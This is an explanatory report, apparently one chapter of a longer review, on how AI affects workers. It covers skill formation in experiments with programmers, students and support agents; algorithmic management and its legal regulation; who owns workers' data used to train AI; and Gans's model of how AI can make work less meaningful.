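In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether people learn a new skill when AI helps with the work. They recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two short tasks with it. A randomly chosen half could use a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o that could see their code and write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

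The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for the group without AI, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The AI group was only about two minutes faster on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But everyone in the AI group finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without AI did not. Some AI users lost time by spending up to 11 minutes writing questions for the chatbot.

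The gap was widest on debugging questions, which test whether someone can tell that code is wrong and why. Programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them alone, and Shen and Tamkin think this is how they learned. Debugging is also the skill people need to check AI-written code. Huang and colleagues assume this ability in their model of checking, in which Dev was valuable because he caught the AI's mistakes. Shen and Tamkin's result suggests that someone who learns the work with AI from the start may end up more like Carla, who caught few mistakes.

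How people used the chatbot seemed to matter a great deal. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six groups.

| What they did | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write the code, then asked about it until they understood | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
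| Had AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had AI find or fix errors | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The top three groups did about as well as the people without AI, or better. But the groups were tiny. The programmers also chose their own methods, so the more capable or curious ones may have chosen to ask questions. A programmer who let the AI write everything might still have scored badly if told to ask about concepts instead.

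The experiment also gave people little reason to learn. Shen and Tamkin told them to finish as fast as they could, paid everyone a flat $150, and gave them the quiz straight afterwards. An employee who will depend on a library for the next year has more time to understand it and more to gain from doing so. More than half of the participants had at least seven years' programming experience, and the AI users scored lower on average at every level of experience. Experienced workers who have to keep learning new tools may therefore face the same problem as juniors.

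GPT-4o is now an old model, and people had to ask the chatbot for what they wanted. Shen and Tamkin expect AI agents to reduce learning further, because a programmer using one doesn't have to think about what to ask. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) tested coding agents and found that they made people more productive but harmed their understanding.

Programmers' own accounts partly match the experiment's results. In *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), they reported that with AI they spent less time searching documentation, stepping through code with a debugger and talking through problems with colleagues. They also reported losing track more often of what their code was supposed to do. But they said they found and fixed bugs, and solved hard problems on their own, about as often as without AI. If that is accurate, they still practise some of the skills that the AI users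 in the experiment failed to pick up.

### Students given answers or hints

A much larger experiment comes from education. Bastani and colleagues (2025) randomly divided nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey into three groups for maths practice. One group had an AI tutor that would give them the answers. Another had a version of the same AI that held back solutions and gave hints. The third had no AI. All of them then took an exam without it. Catrinescu reports the results relative to the students who had no AI:

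| | Score in practice | Score in the exam |
|---|---|---|
| AI gives answers | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| AI gives hints | 127% higher | about the same |

Here the researchers decided which students got which version, so differences in students' ability or curiosity cannot explain the result, although they might explain the differences between Shen and Tamkin's six groups. Both versions used the same AI model, so the harm to learning came from the way the tutor worked.

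The hints did not help in the exam either, although they more than doubled scores in practice. How well students in either group performed with AI was a poor guide to what they had learned, but employers usually see only how workers perform with AI. A manager whose recruits resolve many more cases than earlier recruits did would have no obvious reason to suspect that they were learning less.

Students differ from employees in two relevant ways. The answer to a homework problem has no use beyond teaching the student, so a tutor can withhold it without delaying any work, while an employer that withholds answers gets its work done more slowly. Employees can also usually keep using the AI, whereas the students had to take the exam without it. But someone who wants to leave an operator role may face a similar test, such as a job interview without AI or a senior post that deals with whatever the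 AI can't do.

Ready answers may also keep beginners from noticing what they don't know. Marcoccia and colleagues (2026), whose work Catrinescu describes, asked people difficult questions and showed some of them AI advice that was almost always wrong. In one experiment, people gave some form of "I don't know" as 35% of their answers without AI and 1% with it. People also became far more confident with the advice, and someone who feels sure of an answer has little reason to look further. Whether advice that is usually right has the same effect remains untested.

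### Customer-support agents who kept some of what they learned

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) offers evidence that people can learn from AI on the job. It studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a large company that introduced an AI assistant in stages, and compared agents who had the assistant with those still waiting for it. The assistant suggested replies during online chats with customers, and agents could ignore the suggestions.

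Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more issues an hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents improved in both speed and quality. The best agents became slightly faster, but their quality fell slightly. In a 2023 version of the study, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that novices and low-skilled agents resolved 34% more issues an hour. They also found signs that the assistant spread the best agents' habits to the others.

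Brynjolfsson and colleagues found evidence from outages of the assistant that agents had learned while using it, so they seem to have kept at least part of their improvement when it was unavailable.

Other people kept little or none of their improvement once they stopped using the AI. The less experienced Norwegian endoscopists returned to near their old detection rate. Shen and Tamkin cite a study by Wu and colleagues in which AI improved people's writing, such as performance reviews, but not the next piece they wrote alone. They also cite Wiles and colleagues, who found that consultants with no technical background could do data science with AI but not without it, and who compared the AI to an exoskeleton.

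The support agents may have learned more because their work is repetitive. An agent sees a good reply, sends it, finds out whether it worked, and will probably need it again that week. A consultant who gets a finished analysis may not do another like it for months. The agents also had to judge each suggestion before sending it, which is closer to working from hints than to copying an answer.

Their assistant was based on GPT-3, a model from 2020. A current system could handle many of those chats alone, and new workers would learn little from chats they never saw. The experiments with newer AI found less learning, but most of them involve programming and last about an hour. It is therefore hard to tell whether people learned less because the AI was better, the work was different, or participants had too little time to learn.

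Even when AI speeds up learning, it doesn't necessarily make workers harder to replace. If the assistant brings every recruit close to the level of the best agents within a few months, each recruit becomes more skilled, but so does anyone who might replace them. Their new skills help them move to another employer only if other employers want those skills, and some of what they learn will be about one company's products.

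### From the first job to the next

These studies were short compared with a career, which can last forty years. Shen and Tamkin's experiment took about an hour, the students' experiment covered one course, and the less experienced Norwegian endoscopists reached their last phase about two years after their first colonoscopy in the trial. None of these studies followed people into a better job or recorded who failed to get one. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, come somewhat closer by comparing the later, independent work of Polish endoscopists who had trained with AI with that of endoscopists who had trained without it. The AI-trained ones did better, but the comparison included only six doctors. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that researchers already have the instruments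 to measure what people learn when they use AI.

In the meantime, economists have used models to work out what could happen over a career. Catrinescu starts from a rule that Caosun and Aral proposed in *The Augmentation Trap* (2026):

change in skill per year = κ × [S̄ × (1 − *u*) − *S*]

*S* is the worker's current skill, S̄ is the highest skill she could reach, *u* is the share of her work she hands to AI, and κ (kappa) is how fast her skill changes. Her skill drifts toward S̄ × (1 − *u*) wherever it starts. The table applies the rule to three hypothetical workers, with S̄ at 1 and κ at 0.5.

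| | Start | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced worker, 40% of work handed to AI | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Beginner, 40% of work handed to AI | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Beginner, no AI | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.82 | 0.99 |

The experienced worker and the beginner with AI end up equally skilled. The experienced worker would notice her skills getting worse. The beginner gets better every year, so she has no way to know that she would have reached a skill level of 0.99 without AI, and her employer might not know either.

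The rule assumes that people build skill only when they work without AI. That fits the results for students who got answers, but it conflicts with what Brynjolfsson and colleagues found during outages. If people also learn from the AI's suggestions, the beginner who uses AI would end up above 0.60, and for some kinds of work she might overtake the beginner who doesn't.

Catrinescu extends the rule to a firm with junior and senior staff. Juniors become senior by practising, without AI, on work that AI can't do, and there is less of that work every year as AI improves. In the main projection, the firm eventually produces new seniors at 37% of the rate it did before AI, but still needs 74% as many seniors as it had before. The shortage begins in 2032. Those figures depend heavily on how quickly AI learns to do the work that now takes experience, which Catrinescu says nobody has measured. The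 remedy in the model is for employers to give juniors some of the hard work without AI and accept that they will do it less well for a while.

Experienced workers could become scarce even if juniors learned as much as ever, because fewer people might choose the career. In Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia's *Immiserizing Automation* (2026), early jobs lead to more productive ones, and automating junior tasks shifts a worker's earnings to later in life. Suppose a young person values a dollar earned in the second half of a career as much as 50 cents earned in the first half. The figures below are hypothetical.

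| | Yearly pay, first half | Yearly pay, second half | What it is worth to her at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled career before automation | $40,000 | $80,000 | $80,000 |
| Skilled career after automation | $20,000 | $100,000 | $70,000 |
| Job that needs no experience | $52,000 | $52,000 | $78,000 |

The worker would choose the skilled career before automation but turn it down afterwards, even though its total pay is the same. Asriyan and colleagues show that losing experienced workers can reduce the whole economy's output in the long run. This happens when automating the junior tasks saves employers only a little money, since a large saving would make up for the loss.

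They also find that the change is Pareto efficient, meaning that no policy could make some people better off without making others worse off. A government that protected junior jobs would help people who start their careers later but make others worse off. In the example, workers who were already senior when automation arrived would have the most to lose, because their pay had risen by $20,000 a year.

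## What changes when software also assigns, times and scores the work?

While an AI system drafts a claims assessor's decisions, other software may do part of her manager's job. Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign, time, monitor or score work, or to discipline workers. A program that fills a rota by fixed rules counts, even if it uses no AI. Algorithmic management can make workers easier to replace even where people still do every task.

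### Six steps from recording to discipline

Employers can automate any one of the six steps in managing work without automating the others. Frederick Taylor's planning office did several of them with stopwatches and slide rules. The hypothetical insurer could apply all six to its assessors.

1. The software records the work. It logs when an assessor opens a file, what she types and how long she talks to the claimant. The insurer then has a copy of methods that only she knew, and a newcomer or an AI system can learn from it. The log can also protect her, for example by proving that she worked through her lunch breaks.

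2. It splits the work into units. One claim becomes a policy check, a phone call, a valuation and a letter. If the assessor now does only valuations, a colleague can take over her queue in the middle of the morning. Of the six steps, this one probably does most to make her replaceable, for the reason Braverman gave. It can also help a beginner, who can start with the easy units and add harder ones.

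3. It assigns the units. The assessor no longer chooses which file to open first. If the software sends fire claims to whoever has handled the most fires, she may never learn about floods. But it may also share out the unpleasant files more fairly than a supervisor with favourites would. Software that assigns hours can call people in at a day's notice, or it can publish shifts weeks ahead and let people swap them.

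4. It sets the pace. Suppose four assessors close 12, 14, 16 and 20 files a day, and the software sets next month's target at their average, 15.5. If the two slowest speed up to meet it, the average rises to 16.75, which becomes the following month's target. The target keeps climbing towards the fastest assessor's 20, although no manager decided to raise it. The insurer could use the same records to notice that someone has too many difficult files and give her more time.

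5. It scores the results. A score can include only what the log captures, so half an hour spent calming a bereaved claimant may count against the assessor. Scores also let a manager who has never met two assessors compare them on a single scale. On the other hand, an assessor who misreads a policy can find out the same day instead of at her annual review.

6. It acts on the score, by awarding a bonus or better shifts, or by issuing a warning or a dismissal. If nobody checks the case first, the assessor has no chance to explain that her figures fell because she was training a new colleague.

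A tool that an employer buys for one purpose often makes others possible. Euronews (2025) describes route-planning software in French logistics that gives drivers live information about traffic and delivery locations but can also lead to extensive surveillance of them. According to Social Europe's *The Algorithmic Workplace*, recent case studies found that such systems often reduce physical risks to workers but can add to psychological ones.

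### What managers and workers report

The OECD's *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) presented the first representative figures from employers in several countries. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, asked more than 6,000 mid-level managers which of 15 tools their firms used. Each tool instructs, monitors or evaluates workers.

| Share of firms using | Any tool | Instruction | Monitoring | Evaluation |
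|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 90% | about 90% | about 90% | about 90% |
| France, Germany, Italy and Spain (average) | 79% | 69% | 67% | 35% |
| Japan | 40% | 25% | 32% | 11% |

More than three-quarters of the American managers reported at least ten of the 15 tools. Fewer firms had software for discipline than for the other steps. Across all six countries, 23% had software to reward good performance and 14% had software to sanction poor performance.

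The OECD reports that 60% of managers said the tools had improved their decisions, but nearly two-thirds of those who used the tools had noticed at least one problem. The most common problem, cited by 28%, was that it was unclear who was accountable for a wrong decision. The software's logic was hard to follow for 27%, and the same share thought it did not adequately protect workers' health.

Workers report much less algorithmic management than managers do. Eurofound, the European Union (EU) agency for research on working conditions, used a 2024 survey of employees across the EU for *Algorithmic management in European workplaces* (2026). In the survey, 19% said a computer program monitored their performance, 18% said one allocated their tasks, and 10% said one determined their working hours. Clerical workers, technicians and machine operators reported the most algorithmic management.

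The two surveys can both be right. The OECD counted a firm as a user if it had a single tool for any of its staff, and its definition includes software that only collects data, such as an electronic time clock. Eurofound asked employees about their own jobs, and some may not know that software ranks them. Eurofound's figures are more useful for the downgrading claim because they come closer to showing how many people work under such systems.

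*Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* (Aloisi and De Stefano, 2026) cites an October 2026 survey of small and mid-sized EU companies, in which 42% used AI or algorithmic management and 36% named performance monitoring among their uses. Monitoring is heavier among people who find professional work through online platforms. WageIndicator's *Algorithmic control shapes platform work* (2026) reports that three-quarters of those in a European survey experienced constant time tracking and half were subject to screen surveillance.

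### AI agents that hand out tasks

With older scheduling and monitoring software, someone has to define the units of work in advance. A warehouse system can send a picker to shelf 14 because an engineer has already broken an order into trips to shelves. An AI agent can start from a goal. Given a disputed flood claim, it could work out the steps, do the ones it can, and ask a person to visit the house and photograph the cellar. It could then check the photographs and ask for more.

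This could extend algorithmic management to work that was too varied for older software. The person who visits the house would no longer need to know why the cellar matters, so the insurer could send almost anyone. An agent might also be easier to work under than a fixed queue, because the worker could tell it that the road is flooded and get a different task.

Nobody has good figures on how many people now take tasks from such agents. The OECD and Eurofound surveys date from 2024 and do not separate agents from older programs. The October 2026 survey combines all uses of AI with algorithmic management. Most of the 18% of EU employees whose tasks came from a program in 2024 were almost certainly dealing with older software. The European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2025), found that most tools still assisted human managers rather than fully automating their decisions, though the tools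 often made work more intense.

### Effects on pace, stress and discretion

In Eurofound's data, employees under algorithmic management more often said that targets and machines set their pace. They also reported heavier demands of almost every kind, especially workload and time pressure. More of them had what Eurofound calls job strain, meaning that a job's demands exceed the resources it offers, such as autonomy and support.

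Job strain was most closely linked to automated scheduling and performance monitoring, and least to automated task allocation. Among people whose jobs were already strained, monitoring was associated with slightly more exhaustion and conflict between work and family. Task allocation made no difference to them. Scheduling software appeared to ease their strain slightly, but this result was only borderline statistically significant.

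A second European study, by Mariscal de Gante Martin and Villani (2026) of the European Commission, used a survey of workers in all 27 EU states. Algorithmic management was associated with less autonomy, fewer chances to take breaks and more stress. The link with lower autonomy was strongest where software controlled how people did a task and how fast. This fits Eurofound's mild result for task allocation, because a program that gives an assessor her next file may still let her decide how to handle it.

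Both studies compare different people at one time, so they cannot show that the software caused the strain. Employers may install monitoring mainly in jobs that were already hectic, such as call-centre work. Mariscal De Gante Martin, Gonzalez Vazquez and Fernandez Macias (2026), in *Job quality and the platformisation of regular work*, found the harmful associations almost entirely in central and eastern Europe, while job quality in western Europe was generally no worse under these systems. They attribute the contrast to labour-market institutions, though differences in industry or software might explain part of it.

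Experiments are better at showing cause, and two of them found benefits. In *The Impacts of Algorithmic Work Assignment on Fairness Perceptions and Productivity* (2022), Bai, Dai and colleagues ran a 15-day trial in a warehouse of the Chinese company Alibaba. A machine gave half the workers their lists of items to pick, and a person gave the other half theirs. The same rule produced all the lists, but workers who got theirs from the machine thought the process fairer and picked 16–18% faster. Since their assignments were no fairer, they were responding to whether a machine or a person seemed to be in charge. The effect might reverse if workers came to distrust the machine, and the trial was too short to show whether it would.

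In the other experiment, *The Janus Face of Artificial Intelligence Feedback* (Tong, Jia and colleagues, 2021) found that employees at a financial technology company performed better when feedback on their calls to customers came from an AI system rather than from managers. Telling them that the feedback came from AI lowered their performance, though less for longer-serving employees. Employers therefore have a reason to hide the source, the kind of secrecy that transparency laws try to prevent.

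Higher output benefits the employer but does not show that the job got better. The picker who works 17% faster may be more content or just more tired. *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management* (Milanez, 2025) reports a laboratory experiment on consultation in which managers, workers and their representatives agreed on designs for a new technology. The participants judged that these designs would improve jobs and keep the productivity gains, but nobody measured the jobs afterwards. Workers in Finland can avoid the harm if they know how their employer uses the software, according to a survey report from FEPS, a European policy foundation, but fewer than half were satisfied with what their employer told them or felt able to influence its use.

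### Recording what experts know

Records of work can also be used to teach an AI system how the best workers do it. AI firms that build customer-service assistants often ask a client for recordings of its top performers. *Labor as Capital* (Cullen, Li and Li, 2025) considers how this affects the workers recorded. An employer used to have to keep paying an expert for as long as it wanted her expertise. Once it has recorded her methods, it can keep them after she leaves and pass them on to less skilled colleagues.

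In their model, one firm deals with its workers over two periods. In the first, people do their jobs and the firm uses the records to train an AI system. In the second, the firm bargains with them again over pay. A worker who shares all her knowledge produces θ (theta). If she and the firm cannot agree, the AI system still produces α (alpha) in her place, perhaps with a low-skilled person operating it. She receives a share γ (gamma) of the difference:

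second-period pay = γ × (θ − α), or nothing if α exceeds θ.

The records lower her pay for the same reason that a lower replacement cost does: the firm loses less if she goes.

A hypothetical firm has two equally skilled workers, who each produce 100 and receive half of the amount being bargained over. They use identical methods, so training the AI on one worker's records works as well as training it on both. The table shows what each worker receives in the second period, including any payment for her data, if both shared everything they knew in the first period.

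| Who owns the records | AI can produce 80 per job | AI can produce 120 per job |
|---|---|---|
| No records, no AI | 50 | 50 |
| The firm | 10 | 0 |
| Each worker owns her own | 10 | 0 |
| The workers own them jointly | 50 | 60 |

Giving each worker ownership of her records does not help, because she cannot stop a colleague from selling his. If they work the same way, the firm can train the same AI on his records, so hers are worth nothing to it. Each sale also weakens the other worker's bargaining position on pay. In practice, workers' methods overlap only partly, so each could charge something for what the others don't know. But as long as the records substitute for one another, the payments add up to less than the full set is worth, and workers can end up worse off than if the AI did not exist.

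Under joint ownership, the workers bargain together over both pay and data. If they refuse a deal, the firm has neither workers nor records, so it has nothing to fall back on. When the AI raises output to 120, the workers and the firm each get 60 per job, up from 50. In this example, if the workers bargained together over pay alone and the firm still owned the records, the firm could fall back on 80 per job, and each worker would again get only 10.

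Under firm ownership, workers who know how the firm will use the records can also hide what they know. They can leave their methods undocumented, discuss problems on private chat accounts or work more slowly. Hiding takes effort, reduces output straight away and makes the AI worse. In the extreme case that Cullen and colleagues analyse, hiding has no immediate downside, so everyone does it and both workers and the firm lose. Hiding works best when colleagues do it too, because a worker protects little by staying silent once others have revealed most of what the AI needs.

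Cullen and colleagues surveyed 1,039 full-time American workers to see whether people would behave like this. Everyone watched a two-minute video about what AI can do at work. For a randomly chosen group, the video also explained that AI systems can learn from records of employees' work. That group scored 35% higher on an index of unwillingness to share knowledge with their employer. They were also more inclined to slow down or avoid monitoring, but that difference could have been due to chance.

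These are mostly stated intentions. For a test closer to real behaviour, the survey asked participants, who earned money by answering surveys, what they would charge for a long follow-up to help train an AI that answers surveys. People who had seen the video about work records asked for $13 more than the others, though this difference was not statistically significant. The gap shrank to $4 when a reminder said that the researchers might use someone else's data if the price was too high. One would expect a smaller gap if competition between workers holds down the price of their data.

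About 70% of those asked favoured individual ownership, making it more popular than joint ownership or a ban on using work data for AI. If the model is right, the most popular policy could leave workers worse off. The case for joint ownership also depends on assumptions. Cullen and colleagues leave out disagreements among workers and assume that a firm can't have AI without its workers' records. But even if its whole workforce refused to share them, a firm might be able to buy records from another company, or a general-purpose model able to do most of the job. Joint ownership should therefore protect workers best where the knowledge is specific to one employer's customers, products or equipment.

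American employees generally have no explicit right to data about their work, and copyright law gives employers the rights to what staff produce on the job. Some have gained control over such material by contract. In 2023 the US actors' union won terms that bar studios from using film recordings to train AI replicas of actors without consent.

### What the law requires

The EU's most specific rules cover people who work through platforms such as Uber and Deliveroo. The Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, gives them the right to be informed about automated systems, to have a person review significant decisions and to contest decisions that affect their working conditions, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). Only a person may close a worker's account. The directive also creates a presumption that the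 worker is an employee, which the platform can rebut, according to the European Commission's *Future of Work in Europe*.

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write these rules into national law, and all but four missed the deadline (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*). Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had passed their laws by the day before (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*). *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (Haász, 2026) also lists Lithuania. The other 23 countries risk fines. Until they pass their laws, couriers there generally can't enforce the directive's new rights against a private company, because an EU directive binds governments, not businesses.

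Protection for ordinary employees is more scattered. The EU's data protection law restricts some fully automated decisions, and its AI Act classes certain employment systems as high-risk, which means they require oversight and transparency. Labour lawyers Aloisi and De Stefano point out that the AI Act doesn't cover management software that falls outside its definition of AI. They add that a system can comply with every privacy rule and still set unreasonable targets or unfair schedules. The rising target in the insurer's office could be lawful under both laws.

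The European Commission has drafted the Quality Jobs Act to cover these employees, and it is due on 15 December 2026. *'You're fired!' EU moves to ban algorithmic sacking* (Euronews, 2026) reports that a leaked draft would ban dismissal by algorithm, let unions request reviews of flawed systems and create a right to disconnect from work. *Draft EU law would ban AI brain monitoring at work* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the drafts would also make governments responsible for keeping algorithmic management proportionate. The drafts would also stop employers from using AI on brain data to assess workers' cognitive abilities, with exceptions that could allow fatigue checks in dangerous jobs. The Commission can still change the text, and the European Parliament and national governments must agree on it before it becomes law.

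The United States has what the OECD calls a patchwork of federal agency enforcement and state and local rules. California's warehouse quota law, AB 701, has directly addressed the pace of work since 2022. Large warehouse employers must tell each worker in writing what her quota is and what could happen if she misses it. They may not enforce a quota that prevents her from taking meal and rest breaks or using the toilet. A worker who thinks her quota has prevented this can ask for the last 90 days of her speed records. The law sets no upper limit on quotas that leave room for breaks and safe work, and it does not apply to offices or call centres.

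## Can work become less meaningful while the worker keeps the job?

Monitoring and rising targets can make a job less satisfying by changing how people do it. In *Replaceable but Employed* (2026), the economist Joshua Gans argues that AI can also make a job less meaningful without changing anything the worker does. In his model, workers care not only about pay but also about producing something useful and about the difference they personally make, which depends on what would have happened without them.

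Eva, a hypothetical hospital employee, writes letters that explain test results to patients in plain language. She likes knowing that patients understand their results, and that they wouldn't have understood them without her. Then an AI system becomes available that could write the letters almost as well. Eva's letters still help patients just as much, but patients could now get decent letters without her. She makes less of a difference, even if the hospital never uses the system.

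Eva has to know about the system for this to happen. An earlier version of the model separated what a machine can do from workers' awareness of it, and awareness caused the harm, according to SmarterArticles' *AI Takes the Meaning First* (2026). A worker who believes the publicity about a machine could therefore find her job less meaningful even if the machine doesn't work yet.

### Who bears the loss

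Suppose Eva's letters are worth $50 an hour to the hospital. She will stay only if her pay plus the meaning she gets from the job is worth at least $40 an hour to her. She values the letters' usefulness at $3 and the difference she makes at $7, so the hospital can employ her for $30. The AI system cuts the $7 to $1.

If pay adjusts freely, the hospital now has to pay $36 to keep Eva, or to hire anyone who feels the same way. Eva is as well off as before, and the hospital bears the loss. But she may lose her job because of the higher wage. Suppose the AI's letters are worth $45 an hour and cost $28 an hour to produce.

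| What the hospital has left per hour | With Eva's original job | After the AI system appears |
|---|---|---|
| Eva writes the letters | $20 | $14 |
| The AI system writes the letters | – | $17 |

The AI system could not have competed with Eva at $30 an hour, but it can now because its existence has made her more expensive to employ. However, her weaker bargaining position may push her pay down.

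Existing contracts can leave the loss with the worker instead. Suppose Eva's contract pays $36 an hour, $6 more than she originally needed to stay, and the hospital doesn't use the AI system because it costs too much to run. When the job loses $6 of meaning, her pay stays at $36. The job was worth $46 an hour to her and is now worth $40, which is just enough to keep her. Her hours and output haven't changed, so the loss wouldn't appear in employment or pay figures.

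Economists call the extra $6 a rent. Gans finds that contracts shift the loss onto current workers only up to the size of their rent. If the contract paid $33, Eva would lose at most $3, because she would leave unless the hospital raised her pay to $36.

### Why a harmful invention can make money

Now suppose pay adjusts freely again, and another company developed the AI system and charges the hospital for access on top of the $28 running cost. The hospital would pay up to $3 an hour for access, the difference between the $17 it could get from the system and the $14 it would get from Eva.

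If the developer charges the full $3, the hospital keeps $14 an hour, down from $20 before the invention. Eva finds other work worth $40 to her, so she is no worse off. The hospital has lost $6 and the developer has gained $3, so together they are $3 an hour poorer. The developer still profits because it sets its fee by comparison with what Eva's work costs after the invention.

This affects which tasks are worth automating. Gans finds that developers can favour the more meaningful, lower-paid task, although one would expect them to go after better-paid work because replacing it saves more. Suppose the hospital also employs a billing clerk who earns $36 an hour for work worth $50 and gets little meaning from it. An AI system with the same costs and output as Eva's would earn its developer $3 an hour there too, but nobody would lose any meaning, so the total would rise by $3. The developer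 has no financial reason to prefer automating the billing job, so if its technology is slightly better at letters than at bills, it will automate Eva's job.

The loss can also occur at employers that never buy the machine. A smaller hospital may send too few letters to justify installing it, but its letter-writers know that it exists. Either they or their employer is worse off, and the developer has no reason to consider this harm because it collects no fee from the hospital.

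These figures leave out benefits to anyone else. A clinic that could never afford a letter-writer might gain far more than $3 an hour. A system that wrote better letters more cheaply could also raise the total despite the lost meaning. Gans shows that a profitable invention can be harmful, but most inventions could still be beneficial.

Some people will also object to counting the lost meaning in full. According to SmarterArticles, Gans's measure of welfare includes meaning even when it depends on beliefs that an honest demonstration might dispel. If Eva had always overestimated how much patients needed her, the AI system has partly corrected a mistake, though she may still enjoy her work less.

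### An experiment with slogans

Nikolova, Milanova and Wang (2026), in *When AI Does the Work*, came close to testing whether people react to AI in this way. They asked 1,511 Americans and 2,117 Dutch people to rate three slogans for a campaign to get the public to drink more water. Everyone saw the same slogans, but some people, chosen at random, read that an AI system had written them, and the rest read that a human professional had.

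People found the task less meaningful when they thought the slogans came from AI, but only by 0.07 standard deviations. A random person who had read about a human professional would report more meaning than a random person in the AI group about 52% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. The effect on behaviour was larger. At the end, everyone could suggest their own slogan, and those in the AI group were 3.4 percentage points less likely to do so, a drop of about 13%. Most of that drop came from the Dutch sample.

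Both groups judged slogans they hadn't written, so the experiment didn't test what happens when a person's own work becomes replaceable. The participants also thought the slogans were worse when they carried an AI label. In Gans's model, a machine makes work less meaningful because it would do the job well, whereas these participants may have lost interest because they thought they were judging poor work.

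Judging AI output does resemble an operator role, however, and other experiments have asked people to imagine such jobs. In one by Sadeghian and colleagues (2024), as described by Nikolova and colleagues, people found work more meaningful when they took an active part in decisions with an AI teammate than when they only supervised a system. In another, by Zhang and Amos (2026), work seemed less meaningful when AI did the creative part, largely because people expected less autonomy and less use for their skills. People reacted more strongly to the imagined jobs than to the slogans, perhaps because it is easier to dislike a job they have only imagined.

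### Are the enjoyable tasks more exposed?

How much meaning workers could lose depends on which tasks AI can do. In *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had 202 American workers rate 171 tasks from official job descriptions. For each task, at least three people who knew it well gave ratings from 1 to 5 on 33 statements and questions about, for example, how free they were to decide how to do the task and how satisfied it made them feel.

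The language model GPT-4o then rated 10,131 tasks from the perspective of workers in each occupation. Its ratings differed from people's by about 1.1 points on average, only slightly more than people's ratings differed from each other.

Ranjit and colleagues measured exposure with an index based on AI patents and counted tasks in the top quarter as exposed. Patents indicate what inventors think AI could do or speed up, not what employers have adopted.

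Seven of the 33 ratings differed between exposed and less exposed tasks. Exposed tasks, such as an art director's basic layouts, scored higher on creativity, happiness and freedom. Less exposed tasks, such as counselling students, scored higher on emotional awareness, meeting in person, building relationships and social connection.

Ranjit and colleagues counted differences as small as 0.1 points if they were statistically significant. A difference of that size would result if one worker in ten rated exposed tasks one point higher. They report that differences within particular sectors were often much larger. When they repeated the analysis with only the human ratings, all seven differences remained except the one for creativity.

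One of the 33 questions asked how meaningful or worthwhile a task felt, but its ratings were not among the seven that differed between exposed tasks and others. Exposed tasks therefore seem somewhat freer and more enjoyable, but not clearly more meaningful. None of the seven ratings measures the difference a worker makes, which is what matters in Gans's model.

### Satisfaction, burnout and quitting

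Surveys mostly don't find that job satisfaction falls where AI is most relevant. We would expect such a fall if AI were already making many jobs much less meaningful. Giuntella and colleagues (2025), cited by Nikolova and colleagues, found that satisfaction was generally unrelated to an occupation's exposure to AI, although people who worked directly with AI reported slightly lower well-being. In Finland, Bryson and colleagues (2026) found that heavier users of AI were as satisfied with their jobs as lighter users, and slightly more engaged in them.

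Both are correlations. Engaged employees may be quicker to try new tools, and people who disliked what AI did to their job may have moved to another one. Noy and Zhang (2023) ran an experiment, which is better evidence of cause, and found that access to ChatGPT raised job satisfaction, but the gain had disappeared two weeks later.

AI use may still be too light to affect satisfaction much. It accounted for only 5.2% of US working hours in early 2026, according to figures that Nikolova and colleagues quote. But light use would not explain why Gans's effect is missing, since his model requires only that workers know what AI can do. Overall satisfaction also reflects pay, hours and colleagues, so it may be too broad a measure to detect that effect.

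The evidence on industrial robots is clearer. SmarterArticles describes a 2024 study by Nikolova, Femke Cnossen and Boris Nikolaev that linked robots to less meaning and autonomy at work in 20 European countries. Robot use grew by an average of 389% between 2005 and 2020, which corresponded to a 3.5% loss of meaning for the average worker. Employers had installed these robots, so changes in people's tasks could explain the loss.

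SmarterArticles also reports a November 2026 study in the journal *Frontiers in Public Health* that surveyed technology employees twice. It linked fear of displacement by AI to burnout, and attributed this to frightened employees overworking to protect themselves. The link was strongest among those who found their work most meaningful. Surveying people twice helps show whether the fear came first, but trouble at a company could cause both fear and burnout. The study concerns people who fear losing their jobs, whereas Eva's job could become less meaningful even if she were sure of keeping it.

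There is little evidence about quitting. Hale (2026), in *A growing number of scientists, engineers and tech workers have seen colleagues*, reports on technical workers who have watched colleagues leave after AI changed their work. We can't tell from such answers how many people left, because several respondents may have the same colleague in mind.

It is also unclear how many workers have this kind of meaning to lose. Julian Jacobs surveyed workers in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India for *What is Work For?* (2026) and found that 81% were satisfied with their jobs and that a third got a sense of purpose, learning or contribution to society from them. One in five would refuse to leave even for a guaranteed income of 120% of their salary, SmarterArticles reports. But a sense of contributing to society may come from the usefulness of the work, which in Gans's model remains when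 a machine arrives.

### Getting rid of dull tasks

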